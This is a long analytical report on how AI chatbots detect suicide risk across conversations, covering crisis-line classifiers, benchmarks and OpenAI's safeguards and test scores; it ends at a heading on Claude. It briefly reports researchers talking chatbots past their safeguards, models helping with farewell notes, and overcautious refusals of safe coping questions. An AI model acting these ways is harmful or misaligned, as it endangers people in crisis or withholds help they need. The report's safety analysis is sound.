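News reports made this sound worse than it was. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, wrote that in about 35% of test conversations the models recognised that a user was suicidal but did not direct them to a hotline. The models had missed a step in these conversations, but when Rein and colleagues examined 200 of them, 77% named a crisis line or emergency service and only 5.5% offered no route to human help at any point. If that sample is typical, the chatbots offered no route to human help in about 2% of the crises they recognised (5.5% of 35.3%).

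Most of these chatbots already give out helplines, but the clinicians still found their replies lacking. The median model met 70% of the criteria for pointing to resources but only 46% of those for de-escalation, which means calming the immediate crisis. The models also did no better as the danger became more urgent, scoring about 70% overall whether the user was planning suicide or already acting. The scoring favours long replies, which have room to meet more criteria. When Rein and colleagues later showed models a reply that included a missing step, the models usually chose their own reply and often argued that leaving the step out was right. The researchers leave open who is correct.

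A chatbot can also give the wrong emergency number. Moen describes a 2025 test of 29 chatbots, most of them apps marketed for mental health, in which 23 offered an emergency number but only five initially gave one that worked where the user was. Most responded as if the user were American. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* also describes the emergency information in that test as often inaccurate. Only five chatbots ever asked directly about suicidal thoughts, so most of the others would have had little information about whether the person needed the number.

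Even a correct hotline number helps only if the person uses it. According to Voss, Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit crisis service, has said it is uncertain who follows through on these referrals and whether the handoff works. DistressBench and the ChatGPT Health study don't cover what happens after the chatbot's reply, so they can't answer either question or show how it feels to be given a number after asking to talk. A might find it faintly absurd after complaining about a job application, while B might think the chatbot wants to end the conversation.

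Whether the policy is good depends largely on these two unknowns. Suppose the company shows a helpline number to all 1,000 senders. One of the five people in crisis calls, and 2% of the other 995, or about 20 people, never mention their feelings to the chatbot again. The call may save a life, but if one of those 20 is in crisis next year, that person may not tell the chatbot. These rates are invented, and with different ones the policy could look excellent or nearly useless. Adding the helpline number to a warm reply, instead of sending it alone, would probably harm A less and make B more likely to keep talking.

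### Always refuse

A chatbot has a strong reason to withhold facts that could help someone kill themselves, because doing so gives B more time and A loses little. But refusing to discuss suicide at all also withholds things that B needs.

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, compared chatbots' willingness to answer questions about suicide with clinicians' views of the danger. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions on a five-level scale by how risky it would be to answer them directly. The researchers then asked each of three chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, every question 100 times. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that all three declined the very-high-risk questions, and that ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones.

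Between these extremes, the chatbots' responses did not match clinicians' judgments well. HealthDay's *chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that the chatbots were about as likely to directly answer low-, medium- and high-risk questions as very-low-risk ones. Moen reports that ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones.

Gemini came closest to refusing every question. It directly answered even the very-low-risk ones, such as which state has the highest suicide rate, only 25% of the time. ChatGPT answered more often overall but declined most questions about coping and treatment, including where to find help online. The chatbots withheld some of the safest and most useful information while often answering questions that the clinicians considered dangerous.

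The RAND team has since repeated the test with newer models. In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the same 30 questions to five models for *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. They asked each question 100 times through the consumer website and 100 times through the programming interface (API) that other companies use to build products on a model.

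| Clinicians' rating of the question | Direct answers, consumer website | Direct answers, API |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Very high risk | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| All 30 questions | 62.2% | 77.4% |

Unlike in the first study, riskier questions were less likely to get a direct answer. But the chatbots no longer refused every very-high-risk question, even on the consumer websites. The two studies used different models, so this doesn't show that any one chatbot got worse. The higher API figures are worrying because a user of a small company's app may get the model without the protections on its maker's website. They are also close to a worst case, since Cantor and colleagues gave the models no safety instructions, which a careful developer would add.

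These studies measure whether a chatbot answered, and sometimes a person in danger needs an answer. In one of the 30 questions, a user reports having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. Cantor and colleagues count a reply that urges the person to contact a crisis line and talk to someone as a direct answer. Their example of an indirect answer begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with requests related to self-harm" and then refers the person to a website. A company that aimed only for a low rate of direct answers would prefer the second reply. The clinicians also rated the questions, not the people asking them, so an innocent question from B counts as low risk.

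A system can also refuse the wrong users. One of the systems in DistressBench returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% when the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% when the user was planning suicide. A test that rewards refusal would count all of those empty replies as successes. A rule about suicide also fails when the user never mentions it, as in the simulations that Axios described, where models helped with farewell notes.

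An overly cautious reply can be useless even when it is polite. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites a study in which only 4% of chatbots' replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based advice on preventing it. The review suggests that developers may have overcorrected towards caution and so missed chances to help people in crisis.

### The case for fixed rules

Fixed rules still have advantages over letting a model decide each time. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that people can learn when to rely on a safeguard only if it behaves predictably. Someone who has seen the banner appear for a mild worry may reasonably take its absence to mean they are fine.

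Simple rules are also easier to audit. A tester can send a message 100 times and count how often the right number appears. Rein and colleagues used 6,901 separate criteria to check whether replies suited the person, and the clinicians who applied a sample of them agreed only fairly well (kappa 0.64). When the clinicians tried to label the safety of every turn in a conversation, their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa about 0.03), and Rein and colleagues abandoned that part of the study. If experts can't agree on where a conversation went wrong, regulators and companies will both struggle to prove whether a flexible system is safe.

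A rule that runs outside the model is also harder for users to get around by arguing. In the seven-day study that Moen describes, researchers tried to talk each chatbot past its safeguards nine times. They succeeded six times with ChatGPT, seven with DeepSeek and eight with Replika. A person determined to get an answer may be just as persistent, but pleading does not change a separate program that adds a phone number or blocks a reply. The gap between the websites and the APIs suggests that such outer layers provide much of the protection, although Cantor and colleagues did not test them separately, and Gemini answered slightly more often through its website.

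These advantages depend on a simple trigger. The ChatGPT Health banner had fixed text, but irrelevant details such as a normal blood test could affect whether it appeared, so it was neither predictable nor easy to check. However, users can avoid a trigger they can predict. If B learns that certain words always bring up a helpline or end the conversation, B can stop using them, and the chatbot loses some of its best evidence.

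The case for fixed rules is therefore strongest when they cover only parts of a reply. A company can forbid its chatbot to give facts usable for self-harm or to praise a suicide plan, and can require it to give the correct number for a local crisis line once a user says they are considering suicide. These rules would rarely affect A, and testers could check whether the chatbot follows them. But they don't determine how the chatbot should answer "I can't do this anymore. I'm so tired," because neither A nor B has yet said anything that would trigger them. That first reply needs a graded approach, or more evidence about who is writing.

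## Does following the whole conversation improve detection?

Multi-turn detection judges risk from a sequence of messages instead of a single one. For example, it considers "I can't do this anymore. I'm so tired." together with anything the user wrote before or after it. This improves detection, though in direct comparisons the gain has often been only a few percentage points. Programs are also better at recognising that a conversation contains a crisis than at recognising when the crisis first shows, and a chatbot has to recognise it while the user is still there.

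### Crisis text lines

Text-based crisis services needed risk models early because they had to decide whom to answer first. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* describes how the American service began in 2013 with a list of 50 words that staff had chosen largely by instinct. If a texter's opening messages contained one of these words, the conversation went to the top of the queue. The list flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" and missed people who used other words to describe what they were about to do.

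By 2017 the service had replaced the list with a model that learned which words and phrases in the first few messages were associated with high risk. On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model raised 52% fewer false alarms than the list, and its miss rate was 13% lower. It classified 90.2% of the conversations correctly, but that figure means little by itself. If fewer than one texter in ten is at imminent risk, a program that flags nobody will be right more than 90% of the time.

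Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that the next system, a group of neural networks, identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk. The system still used only the opening messages, and updating the risk during a conversation was planned for later. Using only the opening messages was reasonable for ordering a queue, since a counsellor then took over.

SR-BERT, a model for the Israeli online crisis service Sahar, does process the whole conversation. An earlier program for Sahar had used only the help-seeker's words and cut long conversations short. SR-BERT avoids both problems in three steps:

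1. A neural network turns each message into a list of numbers separately, so the length of the conversation doesn't matter.
2. The program adds a code for who wrote the message, the help-seeker or the counsellor.
3. Another network processes the messages in order and produces a judgment about the conversation.

SR-BERT also uses a lexicon of 3,094 phrases that psychologists sorted into 25 categories of risk factor, such as loss of hope. During training, the developers hid about 80% of the sentences in a conversation and had the model predict from the rest which risk factors the whole conversation contained. This training helped most in conversations that never explicitly mentioned suicide. Detection improved as the model received more of each conversation. In one example, the risk became clear only after the counsellor asked a clarifying question, and the older program missed the risk.

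Separating imminent risk from suicidal thoughts in general was much harder. Fewer than 1% of Sahar's labelled conversations were imminent cases, and the test set's percentages imply that it contained only 23. A version of SR-BERT found nine of them. After the developers rebalanced the training data, it found 14, and about 40% of the conversations it flagged were imminent cases.

These programs learned to predict a counsellor's judgment, including any mistakes in it, so their results don't show whether a program can predict what a texter will do. Crisis Text Line trained its 2017 model on counsellors' answers to a survey after each conversation, and the neural networks on conversations that counsellors had tagged "Suicide", a wider category than imminent risk. Sahar's counsellors supplied the labels for SR-BERT. They called a risk imminent if they expected suicidal behaviour within hours or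 days, and they reported those cases to the authorities.

*Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) compared 312 imminent cases at Sahar with 2,997 chats involving less urgent suicidal thoughts. Language about a specific plan and intent was the strongest sign of an imminent case, while language about emotional pain, depression or being a burden was a sign of a less urgent one. This fits the earlier argument that the amount of pain in a message is a poor guide to danger, but volunteers probably learn to treat a plan as urgent, so the result may partly reflect their training. The model found 49% of the imminent chats, and 47% of the chats it flagged were imminent.

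*Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of Crisis Text Line, tested how much better a model predicts whether staff will ask emergency services to intervene when it has more of the conversation. The model had to distinguish 206 conversations in which staff did so from 2,152 in which the texter had suicidal thoughts but no plan, means or timeframe. Leaving out the cases in between made the task easier. The model's average precision, roughly the share of its flags that are right averaged over all possible cut-offs, rose from about 0.52 with the first 28 messages to about 0.62 with the whole conversation. It did nearly as well with the first 64 messages as with the whole conversation. Mentions of lethal means contributed about 28 times as much to the predictions as expressions of hopelessness.

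Part of that improvement probably comes from the counsellors' questions. At Crisis Text Line, counsellors ask about suicidal thoughts, then a plan, then access to means, then a timeframe, so the later messages contain the answers. Some of the later evidence may also be circular. Mentions of police and prison were the fourth most useful sign, perhaps because the counsellor had already raised the possibility of sending help. A chatbot that asks no questions could learn much less from a conversation of the same length.

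### How much the earlier messages add

The most direct test comes from group chats. In *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 13,312 stretches of conversation from 20 public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide. In one conversation, someone talks of dying, and a friend's reply makes clear that the person has just lost a game. In another, someone uses slang that looks harmless, and only the surrounding messages show that they mean suicide.

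Wang and colleagues had language models sort each case into six categories, such as no risk, depressed mood and suicidal ideation. The models received either the whole stretch or only the suspicious message. The results are F1 scores, which combine sensitivity (*R*) with precision (*P*), another name for positive predictive value:

*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A program that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but poor precision, so its F1 is low when crises are rare. GPT-5 scored 69.2 out of 100 with the single message and 72.0 with the whole stretch, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 73.4 to 76.4. These gains of about three points are close to the two-point gain in accuracy that Qadir and colleagues found for teenagers' messages.

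Some models did worse with more context, including Qwen3-32B, which fell from 67.9 to 62.5. But when Wang and colleagues trained seven smaller models on labelled examples from the same groups, all seven did better with the whole stretch of conversation than without it, by about 3 to 9 points. Models may therefore have to learn to make use of a conversation. The comparison somewhat favours context, because the annotators and models that produced the labels had the whole stretch.

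The models could recognise most harmless stretches from the first 30% alone, but they recognised suicide attempts poorly until they had most of the conversation. A company that checked only the opening of each chat would miss many of the most serious cases.

An assistant can also have all the earlier messages and still fail to put them together. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a study in which three assistants received the same user messages in three ways. The assistants intervened appropriately in 41.7% of cases when the messages arrived separately and in 87.5% when they were combined into one prompt. When the messages came one after another in a five-turn conversation, the rate was 50.0%, although by the end the assistants had all the information in the combined prompt. Their own earlier replies may have got in the way, or each new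 message may have drawn attention away from the one before. The study measured the assistants' replies, but it suggests that a separate detector might do better if it received the user's messages as one text.

### Finding the message where a crisis first shows

*Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model notices a crisis and when. Its benchmark, CRADLE-Dialogue, contains 600 dialogues with 8,975 turns, 4,527 of them by the user. GPT-5 wrote each dialogue from a real Reddit post, as a conversation between the post's author and a listener such as a friend, therapist or teacher. The researchers had it reveal the crisis early, midway or late in the conversation.

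Four mental health professionals then labelled the users' turns. Besides suicidal ideation and self-harm, they looked for domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment and child abuse, so "crisis" has a wider meaning here than in the rest of this report. They used two kinds of label:

- **Alert** marks the earliest ambiguous sign that something may be seriously wrong. It doesn't specify the type of crisis.
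- **Confirm** marks the first turn at which a specific type of crisis becomes explicit.

Each event gets at most one label of each type, and every label records whether the crisis is ongoing or past. The scheme suits the problem of A and B because a system can flag a concern before identifying what is wrong.

The clinicians assigned 237 Alerts and 476 Confirms. Of the 417 dialogues with a Confirm, 214 (about half) had no Alert, meaning the clinicians marked no ambiguous sign before the user's explicit disclosure. In those dialogues, even a perfect early-warning system would have had nothing to detect before that disclosure.

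The models processed one user turn at a time, along with the conversation before it. Byun and colleagues scored them by micro-F1, which pools labels of all types before calculating F1, so common types count for more. The whole-dialogue score counts a label as correct if it belongs anywhere in the dialogue, while the exact-turn score also requires it to be on the right turn.

| Model | Whole dialogue | Exact turn | Whole dialogue, explicit disclosures only |
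|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.1 | 56.9 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.6 | 53.1 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.0 | 48.9 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on similar dialogues | 68.9 | 51.3 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 33.0 | 66.6 |

Claude's sensitivity was 77% for whole dialogues and 63% for exact turns. Together with the F1 scores, this implies that about 64% of its labels were right for the dialogue and about 52% for the turn. Alerts were the hardest, with an F1 of 49 for ongoing crises, compared with 73 for active suicidal ideation, which covers intent and preparation.

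Two of the published errors help explain these numbers. In one, a user says that the bandages on their legs are rubbing. The listener asks what happened, and the user says that some of the injuries are old and some fresh, and that a girlfriend has suggested a cover story. The clinicians chose Alert, because the user had not said that the injuries were self-inflicted. Five of the six models shown chose confirmed self-harm, and the sixth flagged nothing. All six answers count as wrong, but in a real chat missing the sign altogether would be worse. The other five errors would have done little harm, since either label is a good reason to ask about the injuries.

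In the other, a user wants to report something and says they "really messed up". Three of the six models detected this first sign. The user then explains that an ex "was abusing" them and that they never called the police, which is now causing them trouble. All six models labelled this as past domestic violence, but the clinicians labelled it as ongoing. Byun and colleagues think the models relied on the past tense and missed what the rest of the conversation implied. The case is debatable because the user never says the abuse is still going on, but people often describe a danger they are still in as if it were over.

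Claude's precision would be lower in a chatbot's ordinary traffic, where crises are far rarer than in these 600 dialogues. Only 160 of them, or 27%, have no crisis label. Qwen2.5-72B, the weakest model in the table, flagged 24.5% of the user turns that had no label. If these false alarms occurred at random, about 86% of harmless conversations with seven user messages would contain at least one.

### A detector in three layers

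A detector can also use the conversation to decide how the chatbot should respond. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, describe a system built by the health technology company Sword Health. It sits outside the chatbot, so a developer can attach it to different models. It has three components:

1. **A classifier.** A small language model receives each new message together with all the earlier ones, and labels it as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk of harm to others. The developers tuned it to miss as few crises as possible, at the price of more false alarms.
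2. **A pass-gate.** A larger model, GPT-5-chat, checks the flagged messages against a written policy. It is there to dismiss exaggeration, academic discussion, and accounts of past events with no sign of present danger.
3. **Protocol injection.** If the pass-gate confirms a risk, the system adds instructions to the prompt of the model that will write the reply. They tell it to acknowledge what the user said and offer suitable help, or to ask for clarification first if the signs are ambiguous. The system also keeps track of the crisis so that the chatbot doesn't start the whole procedure again with every message.

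The larger model runs only on flagged messages, which should save time and money. But it can only remove false alarms. If the classifier doesn't flag User B's message, the pass-gate never receives it.

Areias and colleagues tested the system on 400 conversations between chatbots and simulated patients, whose stories came from the same collection of Reddit posts as CRADLE-Dialogue. Licensed psychologists labelled each user message, and a conversation counted as unsafe if any psychologist saw a risk that called for action in any of those messages. The system had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 85% for whole conversations, compared with 57% and 96% for individual messages.

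Much of the gap in sensitivity comes from late flags. In 146 of the 264 unsafe conversations, the system raised its first flag at the same message as the first psychologist to raise one, and in five it was earlier. It was one message late in 37 and at least two late in 55, and it missed the remaining 21. Scoring by conversation counts a flag that comes three messages late as a success, although B might have stopped writing by then.

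The choice of standard matters most for warnings about harm to others. When Areias and colleagues instead counted a conversation as a risk only if most of the psychologists had labelled it as one, the share of these warnings that were correct fell from 84% to 55%. The results for self-harm hardly changed.

At the whole-conversation rates, a detector would find about 1,380 of the 1,500 crises among the million users in the earlier calculation, but it would also raise about 150,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. This estimate is too pessimistic for a general chatbot, because even the safe conversations in the test came from mental health stories. It is more realistic for an app that people use mainly to talk about their distress.

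The system made a clearer difference to the replies. Areias and colleagues split each conversation in two when the system first confirmed a risk, and continued one version with its instructions and one without. They estimate that the instructions raised the chance of an appropriate response from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B, with no clear rise in overreaction and no clear loss of rapport. The psychologists, who didn't know they were comparing two conditions, judged these responses only in conversations where they had found a risk, so the results don't show what a false alarm would be like for User A. The comparison was with no system at all, so it also can't show how much of the benefit came from following the conversation.

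### What context costs

A system that checks every message can be wrong about each one. With a specificity of 96% per message and independent errors, a harmless conversation with ten user messages would have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.96¹⁰). In the test by Areias and colleagues, only 15% of the safe conversations had a false alarm, probably in part because errors cluster in the same conversations. Still, the longer A complains, the more likely A is to trigger a flag.

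An early mistake can affect every later judgment. In CRADLE-Dialogue, each model receives its own earlier labels and an instruction not to label the same event twice. If a model confirms self-harm one turn too soon and follows the instruction, it won't label self-harm again when the user actually discloses it, so it loses points on both turns. In a working chatbot, an early mistake could instead lead to further false alarms. If A jokes about dying in the third message and the system records a risk, later complaints that would otherwise look ordinary may seem to confirm it.

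This is why Archiwaranguprok and colleagues withheld the conversation history from the AI judge in their simulations. They wanted each reply rated on its own merits, and knowing how the chatbot had behaved so far might have influenced the judge. Leaving out the history may lose little for some purposes. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), an AI judge scored each exchange separately, and the average closely tracked the score for the whole conversation. But an average can hide a single exchange whose meaning depends on what came before, such as the one containing B's calm message.

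A longer history also contains more past crises, which a detector can mistake for current ones. The pass-gate's policy requires signs of present danger to avoid this mistake. This protects people who talk about their recovery, but it may miss someone who describes a present danger in the past tense, as the user with the abusive ex did.

The tests rely heavily on invented conversations. In CRADLE-Dialogue, GPT-5 wrote both sides, and none of the seven settings is a conversation with a chatbot. About 90% of the dialogues with an Alert also contain a Confirm, so a model trained on similar data may learn that a hint nearly always means a crisis. Among real users, most hints probably come from people like A. Simulated patients also tend to finish their stories. Areias and colleagues told theirs to share what was relevant and to end the conversation when the scenario was complete. A real person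 may change the subject, lie or log off. Only 47 of the 400 conversations had 19 or more turns, too few to show whether detection stays reliable in long ones.

### Where clinicians disagree

In CRADLE-Dialogue, two clinicians labelled each dialogue independently. Their average agreement (kappa) on turns with a crisis label was between 0.51 and 0.75, depending on the pair and the round. For Alerts about an ongoing crisis, it was between 0.30 and 0.59. The two sets of labels differed somewhere in 277 of the 600 dialogues, and a senior clinician had to make the final decision in 145 of those. A model's F1 on Alerts therefore partly measures how well it matches the final label in cases where clinicians disagreed.

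The psychologists in the Sword Health study agreed more on whether a conversation contained a risk than on where the risk began. When at least two of them found a risk, they placed its start at the same message in 61% of conversations and more than one message apart in 25%. The system matched the first psychologist's timing in 60% of the unsafe conversations it caught. The 61% and 60% figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the system's apparent lateness reflects uncertainty about where a risk begins, since experts disagree about that too. For a chatbot, noticing the risk before the conversation ends may matter more than identifying the exact message where it began.

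### When the evidence about User B accumulates

Suppose B's conversation contains the four messages below, with the chatbot's replies between them. As before, five in every 1,000 people who send the first message are in crisis. Each later message multiplies the odds that B is in crisis by how many times more likely someone in crisis is to send it than someone who isn't, given everything written so far. These multipliers are invented.

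| B's message | Factor | Probability of crisis afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't do this anymore. I'm so tired." | (starting point) | 0.5% |
| "I spent the week sorting out my papers and finding someone to take the cat." | 8 | 4% |
| "Can you make this letter to my parents sound warmer?" | 3 | 11% |
| "Everything's settled now. I feel calm." | 2 | 19% |

The odds start at 5 to 995. Multiplying by 8 gives 40 to 995, a probability of about 4%. The other rows are calculated the same way. No single message would justify much alarm.

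Order matters most for the final message, in which the user says they feel calm. On its own, this message would probably lower the estimated risk, since most people who say they feel calm are fine. But it raises the estimate when the user has spent a week putting their affairs in order and has written a letter to their parents.

Under the CRADLE-Dialogue scheme, B might get an Alert at the second or third message but would never get a Confirm, because B never says anything explicit. Detecting B therefore depends entirely on Alerts, which the models handle worst and the clinicians agree on least. Even the first message is hard to classify, because the models' instructions exclude exhaustion and venting from Alerts but also list "can't go on" as an example of passive suicidal ideation.

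All of this assumes that B mentions the papers, the cat and the letter in one conversation. If B asks for help with the letter on Tuesday and writes the other messages in a new chat on Friday, a detector that follows only the current conversation misses one of the clues. Areias and colleagues did not model risk across conversations, the gap that OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to fill. If B sends only the first and last messages, the sequence adds little, because A might send the same two.

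A direct question could be more informative than any of these hints. In the earlier example, 60% of flagged users in crisis said yes when the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts, compared with 5% of the others, so a yes multiplies the odds of a crisis by 12. If the same rates applied here, a yes after B's first message would raise the probability from 0.5% to about 6%, a larger increase than the news about the papers and the cat produced. A yes after the fourth message would raise the probability from 19% to about 74%.

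## How do ChatGPT and Claude detect a crisis, and how well does it work?

The calculations so far were for a single detector, but OpenAI and Anthropic each use several. One is the model that writes the reply, which both companies train to detect distress and respond to it. Separate programs may also block a reply, display a helpline or hand the conversation to a different model. Both companies publish test scores, but nearly all the scores are for replies in difficult test conversations, so they don't show what share of real crises the systems detect.

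### ChatGPT in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes ChatGPT's safeguards as of August 2025. If a user expressed suicidal intent, the model was supposed to acknowledge their feelings and give them a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. The model was trained to make this referral, so it had to recognise the intent first. A classifier also checked replies and blocked those that broke OpenAI's rules, with stricter protection for minors and logged-out users. This kind of check can block dangerous instructions, but it would probably allow a cheerful answer to User B's calm message.

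OpenAI reported weaknesses in both safeguards. The classifier sometimes underestimated how serious content was and let it through, so OpenAI was adjusting the thresholds. The model's training could also become less reliable as a conversation went on. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide but give an answer that broke the rules many messages later.

A long conversation can make a crisis easier to detect but also make the model's reply worse. A detector has more evidence after 200 messages than after two, but by then the model has also written 100 replies that influence the next one. OpenAI doesn't explain the mechanism in detail. One plausible cause is that language models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, so a model that has repeatedly agreed with a user is more likely to agree again.

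The parents of Adam Raine, an American teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI that same month. They allege that the company's systems flagged his messages about self-harm but that no intervention followed. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged him to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*.

Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can keep recommending help while a separate program keeps flagging the conversation. If the allegation is correct, the system detected the danger, but the flags didn't lead to stronger action. In August 2025, OpenAI sent conversations to human reviewers when it detected users planning to harm others, but it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

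### OpenAI's taxonomies and routing

In October 2025, OpenAI described detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, for handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. They explain how to recognise such conversations and what good and bad replies look like. OpenAI uses the taxonomies to train and score its models, so a high score means that a model follows OpenAI's guides. Whether the model's replies are also good for users depends on how good the guides are.

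More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated the models' replies or gave advice. On 630 difficult examples involving self-harm or suicide, experts found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The updated model scored 91% on an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, compared with 77% for the earlier GPT-5, so its failure rate was about 61% lower. OpenAI also estimates that inadequate replies in real self-harm conversations fell by 65%, but it doesn't say how common they had been.

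Clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. The strength of that agreement depends on what share of the replies they approved, which OpenAI doesn't report. If each clinician approved half, two clinicians would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 74% agreement would give a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.48. If each approved 80%, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and the kappa would be only 0.19. A model could therefore gain a few points on the automated test without clinicians agreeing that its replies had improved.

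OpenAI also began rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This can improve a reply only if the system recognises that the conversation is sensitive, and OpenAI does not report how often its routing decisions are right.

The scores can also change when OpenAI revises a test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), part of the company's published reports on its model tests, compares GPT-5 before and after the October update. Another language model graded the replies, and the score is the share that did not break OpenAI's policy. OpenAI scored the same two versions again for the GPT-5.1 system card and got different results.

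| Self-harm test | Version of GPT-5 | Score in the addendum | Score in the GPT-5.1 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | August 2025 | 0.874 | 0.893 |
| Intent | October 2025 | 0.933 | 0.893 |
| Instructions | August 2025 | 0.805 | 0.858 |
| Instructions | October 2025 | 0.890 | 0.943 |

The addendum reports that the October update gained about six points on the intent test, but the later card reports no gain. Both report a gain of 8.5 points on the instructions test. OpenAI warns that its measurements change over time, and these results show that changing the test can affect scores as much as improving the model.

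### Notes carried between conversations

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes a feature meant to connect clues from separate chats, such as B's letter on Tuesday and calm message on Friday. It works roughly as follows:

1. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note, called a safety summary, about something in a conversation that may matter for safety later.
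2. The system keeps the note for a limited time. OpenAI says the notes are not a general memory of the user.
3. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern and the note is relevant, ChatGPT takes it into account.
4. ChatGPT can then respond more cautiously, for example by calming the situation or refusing to give certain details.

Mental health experts advised OpenAI on when to create these notes and how long the model should consider them. For the notes to help B, something on Tuesday has to seem worrying enough to create one, and Friday's message has to seem serious enough for the model to use it. A request to make a letter warmer may not lead to a note, and a message about feeling calm may not lead the model to use one.

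OpenAI reports these improvements in the share of safe responses on difficult internal tests:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

It doesn't report the share of safe responses before or after the changes, so a 39% improvement could be a rise from 20% to about 28% or from 70% to about 97%. If these are relative increases, the share in self-harm cases was at most 72% across conversations and 67% in long ones before the changes, because no share can exceed 100%. At least a third of the responses in the long self-harm tests would then have fallen short, although OpenAI designed these tests to be hard.

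This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations. But the published results for that earlier test concern users who asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, whereas the May tests included requests that became worrying only in light of earlier messages. A model can be very good at refusing explicit requests and still miss the meaning of B's letter.

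OpenAI also had the summaries rated more than 4,000 times, but didn't say who or what rated them. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could affect a later conversation. For example, if A jokes about dying on Monday and the summary records it as a real intention, A may get an oddly cautious answer on Thursday. In ordinary conversations, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between responses with and without the summaries. The ratings cover only summaries the system wrote, so they don't show how often it failed to write one when it should have.

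The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are closer to B's case. In conversations about self-harm and violence, usually no single message reveals what the user intends, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. OpenAI ran the tests with and without safety information from other conversations, and reports that adding it significantly improved results on every test set. GPT-6 Astra also refused fewer harmless requests than earlier models, so the gains probably don't come simply from greater caution.

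### When simulated and live tests disagreed

In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's default model. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the replacement models, includes a test in which simulated users hold long conversations with the chatbot and adapt their messages to its replies. The score is the share of all the chatbot's messages that comply with OpenAI's policy. An older test uses fixed dialogues and scores only the final reply.

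| Model | Self-harm, simulated users | Self-harm, fixed dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.839 | 0.844 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.852 | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.967 | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.901 | 0.934 |

From June to August, the share of policy-breaking messages in the simulated conversations tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. Results on the fixed test hardly changed, so a company that used only fixed dialogues would have missed the decline. The new model still did better than the May version.

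Scoring each message separately can also make a conversation look safer than it is. If errors were independent, a ten-reply conversation would have about a 29% chance of at least one violation at the June rate and 65% at the August rate. The true chances are probably lower because errors tend to cluster, but OpenAI gives no score per conversation.

OpenAI also tried the new model with real users and saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. It released the model and said it would investigate why the two results differed. The simulated users may have behaved unlike real ones, since OpenAI had made them adversarial and built the test around earlier models' weaknesses. If so, the decline might matter little in practice.

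The live test may also have contained too few relevant cases. Suppose OpenAI had compared a million messages to each model. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent, so about 500 of the messages to each model would be relevant. If the new model doubled the rate of bad replies to these messages from 1% to 2%, the number would rise from five to ten, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI doesn't report the size of the test, so it may have been far larger.

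Even a very large live test can miss bad replies to people in crisis, because the monitoring system can count them only if it detects the crisis. If it classifies B's calm message as harmless, it will probably classify a reply congratulating B as harmless too. In a simulation, the researchers decide what the user intends, so they can count the crises that the chatbot misses.

### Claude's classifier and banner

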